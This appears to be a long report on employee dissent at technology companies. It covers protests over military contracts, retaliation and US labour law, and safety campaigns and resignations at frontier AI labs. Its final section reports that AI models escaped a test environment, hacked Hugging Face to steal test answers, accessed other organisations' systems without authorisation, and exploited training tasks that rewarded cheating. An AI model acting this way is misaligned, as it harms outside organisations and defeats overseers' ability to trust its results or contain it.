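The weak job market may have had more effect on how many people protest. When Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, its internal message boards stayed remarkably quiet, according to people who spoke to the Daily Herald. The following month, one Google employee asked, "Where is the petition?" In February, software job adverts were about a third below their pre-pandemic level.

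But participation did not follow the job market closely either. Only about 90 Google employees backed the Nimbus letter in the boom of 2021, compared with about 1,000 who opposed the Pentagon deal in the much weaker market of 2026. The two letters differed in subject and secrecy, so the comparison is rough. In These Times reports that organising against military work has grown significantly since Israel's war in Gaza began in October 2023. Technology companies announced 168,032 job cuts that year, so some employees evidently cared enough about the war to accept a greater risk.

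The layoffs could still have reduced turnout. The counts can't rule out that, without them, perhaps 2,000 people would have opposed the Pentagon deal. But they do show that a moderately large protest took place despite a bad job market, and that a good job market was not enough to produce a large one.

### Did scarce workers keep protesting?

The weak market affected some workers more than others. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that job adverts mentioning AI rose by more than 130% between early 2020 and the end of 2025, while adverts as a whole rose by about 6%. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that US software listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers had fallen 20%. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reported that overall demand for engineers had stalled again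 by November 2026.

If a weak job market discourages protest, the AI researchers whom companies were still competing to hire should have remained more willing to object than other staff. There is some evidence that they did. The DeepMind letter of 2024 drew signatures from about the same share of staff as the Maven letter had in a much better job market. In 2026, Alex Turner's petition quickly gathered signatures from Google's AI researchers, and several OpenAI employees openly criticised their company's Pentagon deal.

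These people also had other reasons to protest. They were building the models the military wanted, and those at DeepMind could appeal to the promise Google made when it bought the laboratory. A better test would compare how AI researchers and easily replaced engineers at the same company responded to the same letter. Scarce skills also did not guarantee job security. Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI and risk divisions in October 2025, according to Entrepreneur.

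Being hard to replace may have made some staff more willing to protest, but it did not make Google give way in 2024 or 2026. OpenAI amended its contract, but it was also losing customers. The job market therefore explains who protests somewhat better than it explains who succeeds. It may also help explain why companies have become more willing to fire protesters, since ordinary engineers are now easier to replace.

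### What employees say

Several current and former employees blame the job market. Their statements are testimony, mostly from critics of the companies. William Fitzgerald, a former Google employee who now works for an advocacy firm, told the Daily Herald that "employers feel they can get away with stuff". Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020, had the impression that people there were depressed and scared. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that automation was reducing headcounts and making it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Maven.

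These accounts are good evidence that people feel afraid, and fear can keep someone from signing even if the risk is small. They are weaker evidence about why managers refuse, because none of the speakers took part in those decisions. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, also said that layoffs had weakened employees' leverage, but she gave another reason too. After Maven, Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that employees had used to organise.

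## Retaliation, closed internal forums and labour law

The first prominent complaints of retaliation at Google date from early 2019, more than three years before the large technology layoffs. Retaliation therefore fits the timing of Google's harder line better than the job market does. It fits other companies less well, because Microsoft and Salesforce refused their employees' demands in 2018, before any well-known dismissal. Companies have nearly always denied punishing dissent and said that the employees broke rules on data, conduct or communication.

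### The walkout organisers

In April 2019, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, two organisers of the Google walkout, accused the company of retaliation in an internal letter (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). Stapleton, who had worked at Google for almost 12 years, wrote that two months after the walkout, the company told her it was demoting her and taking away half her staff. After she complained to human resources, her manager started ignoring her and other people got her work. Google investigated and reversed the demotion only once she had hired a lawyer.

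Whittaker worked on AI ethics at Google and at the AI Now Institute, an outside research organisation she had co-founded. She wrote that after Google dissolved its ethics council, the company told her she would have to give up that work to keep her job. Google replied that it often reassigns people and said, "There has been no retaliation here".

Both women left within months. Stapleton wrote that her department's leaders had given her "a kind of scarlet letter" that made it hard to do her job or find another, according to VentureBeat's *Google walkout organizer walks away* (2019). Neither complaint is known to have led to a legal ruling.

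Google had once rewarded internal activism. The Los Angeles Times reported that Liz Fong-Jones received company-wide awards and extra stock in 2013 and 2016 for her activism. When she gave notice in early 2019, Google pressed her to leave a month earlier than she had planned.

### Google's dismissals of November 2019

On 25 November 2019, Google fired four software engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Google's security team cited "clear and repeated violations of our data security policies" in a memo reprinted in South China Morning Post's *Google fires four employees, including staffer tied to protests*. The engineers told Bloomberg News that the real reason was their opposition to Google's work with US Customs and Border Protection (Fortune, 2019).

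Berland later testified that he had subscribed to certain colleagues' calendars, which staff could open, to find out what an anti-union consultancy was doing for Google. Within weeks of firing him, Google also fired Kathryn Spiers. She had written a browser pop-up telling colleagues who visited the consultancy's website that they had a right to organise.

In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law at private companies, accused Google of illegally firing Berland and Spiers (Abril 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). It initially dismissed the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman, but revived them after President Biden replaced its general counsel.

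Berland settled in 2021 and the others in March 2022. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that none of the four got their jobs back. By then, a judge had ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, its secret campaign against union organising from 2018 to 2020. The company's director of employment law had said one aim was to "convince them that unions suck". The engineers' lawyer told Dave and Love of Reuters that they had weighed settling against the chance to reveal more of this evidence. Google denied wrongdoing throughout.

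### Amazon's climate organisers

Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa in April 2020, after they had organised employees over climate change and, early in the pandemic, over warehouse conditions. The company said it fired them for "repeatedly violating internal policies" (Meyersohn, *Amazon settles case with former employees who claim they were illegally fired*). Gizmodo reported that those policies barred employees from discussing Amazon's business practices without a manager's approval.

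A year later, the labour board found that the dismissals broke the law (Day, 2021, *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says*). Amazon settled in September 2021. It agreed to pay the women's lost wages and to post a notice telling its technology and warehouse workers nationwide that it could not fire them for organising, GeekWire reported.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

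Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She set conditions for complying and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google cut off her access that December and said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her.

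Mitchell then searched her work account for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired her in February 2021, saying she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data. Neither departure is known to have led to a legal ruling.

### The Nimbus dismissals

Google responded much faster to the sit-ins of 16 April 2024 against Project Nimbus. It fired more than two dozen people the next day and about 50 in total. A spokesperson told CNN that the company had "carefully confirmed and reconfirmed" that everyone it fired was directly involved in disruption inside its buildings. No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the protest, said some of those fired had not directly taken part.

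Some of the dismissed workers filed a charge with the labour board on 29 April. They argued that the protest was peaceful and directly connected to their working conditions, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The public docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed the case as open in May 2026 and showed nothing after the original charge, although such dockets omit some steps.

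### Microsoft's dismissals

In October 2024, Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr and a second organiser of a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, saying only that it had followed internal policy. It fired at least seven more employees in 2025. Two had interrupted an anniversary event in April, and one had interrupted a speech by Satya Nadella, the chief executive, in May. The other four were fired in August after protests at the company's headquarters, which Microsoft called serious breaches of its policies. The 2024 dismissals led to a legal opinion in July 2026 that matters to any employee who objects to one of their employer's customers.

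### How Google made it harder to find allies

Most employees never start a campaign, so they never risk dismissal. To start one, they have to learn about a project and find colleagues who share their objections. In 2018, most Google employees learned about Project Maven from a single post on the company's internal social network.

Without an internal forum, organising is slow and risky. Suppose that one employee in 20 would sign a letter. A forum post read by 20,000 employees would reach about 1,000 willing signers. An organiser who has to approach people individually needs about 20 conversations for each signature. If one colleague in 100 would tell a manager, the organiser has a 63% chance of being reported within 100 conversations. These numbers are invented to illustrate why closing a forum can reduce turnout even if nobody is punished.

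Laura Nolan told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that Google closed its internal social network and many mailing lists because of what it had learned from the Maven campaign. She had left the company before most of this happened, so her account is better evidence of the effect than of Google's motive. Google also had a commercial reason to retire the network, since it closed the public version, Google+, in 2019 after low use and security flaws.

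In August 2019, Google introduced new speech rules that discouraged political discussion on internal channels. The Los Angeles Times reported that moderators of some of the largest mailing lists began asking members to take politics elsewhere. Moderators also deleted a post and several memes criticising Google for hiring a former Department of Homeland Security official. Deleting a post prevents its writer from finding out which colleagues agreed with it. Google said employees had asked for clearer rules.

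Google's data security policies also barred employees from searching for certain "need to know" documents. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had learned from internal documents that Google intended to work with the border agency. Such a rule makes contracts harder to discover and gives the company a reason to dismiss employees who look for them. Companies need to protect customers' data, so the rule by itself is not evidence of retaliation. Duke argued that the case depended on whether Google enforced it mainly against activists.

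In autumn 2019, Google installed a browser tool that flagged calendar invitations to more than 100 people. Some employees saw the tool as an attempt to detect organisers. Google said it was a reminder not to fill up colleagues' calendars. Fortune (2019) reported that Google denied using browser tracking or its anti-union consultants to curb activism.

That November, Google also cut its all-staff meetings to one a month and limited them to business topics. Pichai blamed leaks and falling attendance. The Maven organisers had made sure somebody asked about the contract every week, so the change removed most of their chances to question executives in front of thousands of colleagues.

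Other companies have restricted internal speech. Platformer reported that in 2024 Meta removed employees' posts supporting people in Gaza from its internal network. Gebru told the Daily Herald that current employees say Google now controls more tightly what its AI researchers publish. Google replied that it contributes hundreds of papers a year.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". The right applies whether or not a workplace has a union, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains. An employer that fires someone for exercising it breaks the law.

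According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an employee's conduct must pass two tests to be protected. It must be concerted, which normally means that several employees act together, though one person trying to start group action also qualifies. It must also be for mutual aid or protection, meaning that it concerns their interests as employees. A petition for higher pay easily passes both tests, but a petition to drop a military customer, though plainly concerted, may fail the second. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that employees may campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but that protection ends when the link to their interests as employees becomes too weak.

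Google relied on this limit in the case over the 2019 dismissals, when its lawyer told the labour board that employees have no right to protest the company's clients. The settlement left the argument unresolved.

The board's lawyers took a similar view of the Microsoft case in an advice memorandum, a document that tells a regional office how to handle a difficult case. According to the text published by the NLRB, the petition from No Azure for Apartheid, the group behind the vigil, called for an end to contracts with Israel and for Microsoft to protect the safety and speech of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. The second demand is much closer to a working condition. Microsoft punished nobody for the petition, but it fired two people for organising the later event, which combined a walkout, a vigil, speeches and a fundraiser. The lawyers concluded that the event's connection to workplace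 concerns was too tenuous, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026).

Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* explains that advice memoranda do not bind the board, but lawyers treat them as a good guide to how it will rule. Hugh Murray, a labour lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, thought such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently.

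Employees can strengthen their position by tying an objection to their own jobs. A demand to know what their code is for, or to be able to refuse weapons work without penalty, concerns working conditions more directly than a demand to cancel a contract. But employees who make these narrower demands are asking for less, since a company can let an engineer transfer and keep the customer.

Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer may fire workers who seize its premises, which is a serious problem for employees who occupy an executive's office. According to the March 2026 memorandum that Barnes & Thornburg discuss, an employee lost protection by posting a link to a confidential internal meeting. In September 2026, the board withdrew rules that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according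 to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

### Supervisors have no protection

Congress excluded supervisors from the act in 1947. The exclusion depends on authority rather than job title, and covers anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. An engineer who reviews colleagues' code would normally remain protected, but one who manages those colleagues might not.

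Stapleton managed staff, and Gebru and Mitchell led a research team, so even if Google had punished them for organising, it could probably have argued that the act protected none of them. This lack of protection weakens staff dissent where it might otherwise have most leverage, because researchers who are hard to replace often lead teams.

### Slow cases and small remedies

A dismissed employee has six months to file a charge with the labour board. A regional office investigates and issues a complaint if it finds merit and the parties do not settle. An administrative judge then hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to the board's members in Washington and then to a federal court. The president appoints the board's general counsel, who controls which cases go forward. A change of president can therefore end or revive a case, as happened with the Google engineers.

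Amazon settled about 17 months after dismissing staff, and Google after 28. Microsoft's vigil organisers waited 21 months for an opinion that went against them.

SpaceX fired eight engineers in 2022 after they circulated an open letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asking the company to enforce its harassment policy. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) issued a complaint in January 2024, but SpaceX challenged the agency's constitutionality in court and won an order halting the case. In February 2026, the NLRB dropped the complaint for a different reason, having decided that SpaceX is a transport company and falls under the separate law for railways and airlines (Proskauer, *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*).

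Musk merged SpaceX with his AI company, xAI, in early 2026 (Fox Business, *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*). If SpaceX's exemption extends to xAI's engineers, they could not take a dismissal to the labour board.

Workers who win their cases also receive little. The board can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages, according to *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* (Eidelson, 2021). It also deducts what the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. An engineer on $300,000 a year who took three months to find an equally paid job would receive about $75,000. If all 50 people in the Nimbus dismissals had won that amount, Google would have owed less than $4 million, a tiny fraction of the contract's value.

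In 2021, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) told the board's lawyers to seek fuller remedies, but the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* lists those instructions as rescinded in February 2025.

Workers can also sue under state law, though often for little money. A California suit over Google's restrictions on employees' speech began in 2016, after the company's Nest division fired a worker for criticising its management on Facebook. According to Semafor's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism*, most of the settlement was to go to the state, leaving about 100,000 employees with $20 to $70 each.

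Publicity may hurt a company more than legal remedies do. Google settled with its engineers when its chief legal officer was due to testify and it faced an order to release its anti-union documents. But Spiers, who had wanted her job back, told Vice that the process gave workers no real recourse against a company prepared to defend its dismissals in court.

### Did dissent fall after the dismissals?

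Protest at Google continued after the complaints of early 2019. That November, 1,100 employees asked the company to publish a climate plan and stop working with the oil and gas industry. The dismissals may have contributed to the dip in white-collar protest across the industry in 2020, but protest recovered in 2021, so any effect was brief.

The later dismissals did not end dissent either. About 200 Google DeepMind employees signed their letter against military customers a month after the Nimbus dismissals. At Microsoft, protests escalated from a vigil to the occupation of an executive's office in the ten months after the first two dismissals. Microsoft fired four more people, and a month later it cut off services to the Israeli military unit. In These Times reports that many dismissed workers are still organising years later. Although they can no longer refuse to do the work, they also no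 longer risk being fired for protesting.

Some suspensions and dismissals provoked protests. More than 200 people demonstrated in San Francisco in November 2019 after Google suspended Berland and Rivers. Tim Bray, a vice-president at Amazon, resigned in 2020 because the company had dismissed critics. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, far more than signed any later letter objecting to a Google customer.

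But these protesters were defending colleagues, so retaliation may have helped shift dissent from the company's choice of customers to its working conditions. Tan and colleagues found this shift at companies where social activism had come first. Management can contain a dispute about one dismissal more easily than a demand to give up a government contract.

Counting protests also misses the people who stayed silent because the dismissals frightened them. Matthew LaBrot, whom Tesla fired in 2025 over a website calling for Musk to resign, told the Daily Herald that companies had "set the precedent that you don't say anything or else you get fired". That is only one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the quiet on Google's message boards in February 2025.

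### Retaliation or the job market?

If a weak job market makes retaliation less risky for companies, they should fire more protesters when jobs are scarce. Google fired about ten times as many people over Nimbus in 2024 as it had in late 2019, which is consistent with this. But the Nimbus protesters occupied offices, which is much more disruptive than reading colleagues' calendars, the conduct at issue in 2019, so Google might have fired them in any job market.

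Companies dismissed critics even when the job market was strong. SpaceX fired engineers who had spoken out in mid-2022, when software vacancies were at their peak. The anonymous Nimbus letter of 2021 showed that employees also feared retaliation before the market weakened. Fear of retaliation therefore had some effect independent of the job market, although nobody has measured how much the later layoffs added to it.

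The closed forums probably kept more employees from signing the letter against Google's Pentagon deal than the dismissals did. In July 2026, union leaders gave Pichai a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is almost as many as had signed the Maven letter, and more than four times as many as had signed against the Pentagon deal three months earlier. The union petition concerned a working condition, so its signers had more legal protection and more to gain personally. They also already knew about the layoffs, whereas many of their colleagues had never heard of the Pentagon deal or the letter against it, so fear cannot be why those colleagues did not sign.

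## Staff dissent over safety at the frontier AI companies

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees made the most effective threat to quit in the technology industry. More than 700 of about 770 said they might leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired, and he returned within days. But they were defending their management, and no campaign over safety has since had comparable support. Employees who think their companies are taking too much risk have mostly resigned, warned the public or asked governments to act, and have seldom changed a specific decision.

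### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company and had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. OpenAI's founders had intended this structure to let the board overrule commercial interests.

By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, and then resign. The signers wrote that they might otherwise follow Altman to Microsoft.

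A signature is normally poor evidence that someone will leave, but these employees had somewhere to go. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI laboratory and, according to the letter, had promised everyone at OpenAI a job there. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match their pay. Staying could also cost them money, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might collapse with Altman gone.

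The threat may still have been partly a bluff. Employees later told Business Insider that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft and that colleagues had pressed them to sign. But the board could not test the threat without risking the whole company.

Displacement strengthened the staff in this case, though it usually weakens them because a customer can turn to another supplier. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models. If the staff had moved there, the directors would have kept an almost empty company while the same people built the same technology under Altman, whom the directors distrusted, with no non-profit board above him. By holding out, the directors would have lost the oversight they were trying to exercise. They also had few allies, since investors and senior managers backed Altman and the board had given the staff no detailed reasons for firing him. Ilya Sutskever, the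 chief scientist, signed the letter after voting as a director to remove Altman.

Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors had not made that argument to the staff at the time, so the signers did not knowingly choose Altman over safety, but they did use their leverage to break up the only body that could overrule him.

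A safety campaign could hardly recreate these conditions. A competitor would have to offer every employee a job, investors would have to support the demand, and employees would have to expect a win to raise the value of their shares. Delaying a model would probably lower it.

### Safety resignations and exit agreements

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team studied how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Leike wrote in a post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Less than two weeks after Leike's post, it set up a Safety and Security Committee within its board, possibly in response to the departures. But Altman was one of the committee's first members, and OpenAI announced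 the committee together with the news that it had started training its next major model.

Most people who left OpenAI said much less than Leike. Vox reported that month that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and forbade them to reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

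Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

This is one of the clearest successes of staff dissent. OpenAI made the concession the critics wanted within days. That took a journalist with leaked documents as well as employees willing to talk, and OpenAI had little to lose by conceding. It said it had never taken anyone's shares, and keeping the terms would have put off the researchers it wanted to hire. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had restricted criticism and said it would not enforce those terms. Google DeepMind researchers were still objecting to such clauses in November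 2026.

### A "right to warn"

Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because the companies had a great deal of information about risks that they did not have to share. Laws protecting whistleblowers were little help, since they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signers asked companies for four commitments:

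- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away shares
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first point. In October 2024, it published a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns about Anthropic. No frontier AI company is known to have accepted the last point in full. Doing so would have meant giving up control over what staff disclose, whereas the other commitments mainly required new procedures.

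### Releases and other decisions that staff opposed

Employees have found it easier to change company rules on speaking out than to change what their companies release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on schedule in May 2024. Members of its safety team later told The Washington Post that they had felt pressure to finish testing in about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the test results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

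In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within a few days of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI that month, objected to its decision to start testing advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would learn to manipulate people using what they had confided to the chatbot, but it went ahead with the tests.

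In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved its plan for an adult mode after staff and investors questioned it. The mode would have let ChatGPT produce erotic text for users who had shown they were over 18. Altman had announced the plan in October 2025, and the company had postponed it more than once. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, opposed the plan, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and cited a colleague's complaint, which she denied.

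Staff probably influenced that decision, but several other factors also favored it. OpenAI's advisers on mental health had opposed the mode, the company's system for estimating users' ages made mistakes, and the company was dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products. It also lost no existing customers by giving up the mode.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees joined a larger dispute by asking a court to let them argue against the company's plan to free its business from the non-profit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May. It said it had decided after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the change. The former employees could supply evidence about what OpenAI had promised recruits, but the attorneys general had much more leverage.

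### Pacing the Frontier: who signed and what they asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest collective statement by AI employees about safety, appeared on 28 July 2026. It argued that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. It also said that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow the whole field. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

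The signers wanted the option of a pause but did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause".

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more than 1,300 by early September. At least four-fifths of the signatories had therefore signed by the time the statement came out. The organisers had evidently gathered those names privately, whereas the Maven letter gained signatures where Google's management could see it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two non-profits that helped, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. Steven Adler, a former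 OpenAI employee, co-founded Guidelight.

Support varied considerably between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints figures from Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers at each company by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
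| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

LinkedIn is a rough guide to headcount, and the figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high because some of the signers counted there work elsewhere in Google. All of them together make up about 0.1% of Google's workforce. Anthropic's share is higher than the roughly 6% of Google employees who signed the Maven letter, but Anthropic's employees were signing a document that their chief executive had also signed.

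At least five Anthropic co-founders signed, including Dario Amodei. OpenAI's signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Meta's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's head of AI safety also signed. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

### Is it dissent if management signs?

OpenAI, which had helped with the wording, and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours. The statement was not dissent by the definition used for the other campaigns, because the signers opposed no decision by their employers and demanded nothing from them. It was closer to joint lobbying, in which managers and staff asked the government to solve a problem that none of their companies wanted to tackle alone.

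Some signers were dissenters. An early copy of the list includes Leo Gao and Aidan McLaughlin, who had criticised OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind three months later over military work. Micah Carroll, who studies misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, which goes much further than OpenAI's endorsement. Others were lukewarm. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

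In the same early copy, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. That is a high proportion for a statement that carried so little risk at the two companies with the most signers. It suggests that a letter criticising management would attract far fewer named supporters, although some of the anonymous signers may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the statement understated the danger. He argued that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that nobody would open a bridge on those odds. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it, because a blunter text would have lost many of the most senior signers. That seems right tactically, but it meant that any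 company could endorse the statement without changing its plans.

The US government gave the signers a mixed response. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But the White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and published an accord encouraging companies to admit outside evaluators, as Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Nobody has shown that the employees' statement led to either step.

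The endorsements could still help staff later, because they can now compare their company's lobbying with a position it has publicly adopted. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of lobbying against what they say in public, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in several states.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the statement in July and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X.

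He thought the two companies were failing in different ways. Many people at OpenAI, he said, had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him asking former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions.

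Companies often suspect that such warnings are marketing, but Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there own no shares until they have stayed for six. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, though. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, so his account is evidence of pressure on the company, not of any particular misconduct.

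Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

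Their replies made Coxon's account much harder to dismiss as one man's grievance. In the Maven campaign, Google's managers disputed what their critics said about the contract, whereas these replies show that Anthropic's leaders shared most of Coxon's fears but disagreed with him about what followed from them. Exposing the danger puts little pressure on managers who already talk about it themselves.

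Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and several chief executives called for a slowdown in the days that followed, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four days after the resignation, but Anthropic had already said on 31 August that it would soon explain how it meant to help pace the field. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei said he changed his mind because AI systems were getting better at building their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The executives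 already held these views, though Coxon probably brought them a far larger audience.

### What caused the training pauses?

On 21 July 2026, a week before the employees' statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training that summer.

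Some people gave the employees credit. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had signed the statement, wrote "Pacing the frontier success story?" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In a later article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), Nolan writes that the companies acted "partly in response" to the growing concern, including the statement. But the order of events suggests that they were responding mainly to the security incidents.

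| Slowdown in 2026 | What stopped | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Faulty tasks that rewarded cheating |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra |
| Anthropic, July and August | Some security tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Claude's unauthorised access to real computer systems |
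| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of alignment and security |

OpenAI stopped some of its research immediately after the attack, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By the day after the employees' statement appeared, Altman had said that the breach had forced a pause in training. OpenAI's safety policy also committed it to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

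Anthropic had no equivalent rule, having dropped its pledge to stop development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes. It started reviewing its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions the employees' statement only when discussing coordination between companies, and attributes the company's own pauses to the incidents.

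Companies often have a motive to deny that staff influenced them, but that motive was weak for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both had endorsed the statement and thanking their employees would have been good publicity. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have paused training that summer, although their employees signed too, which fits the view that incidents mattered more than signatures. But OpenAI and Anthropic had the most signers, so the number of signatures could also explain the difference.

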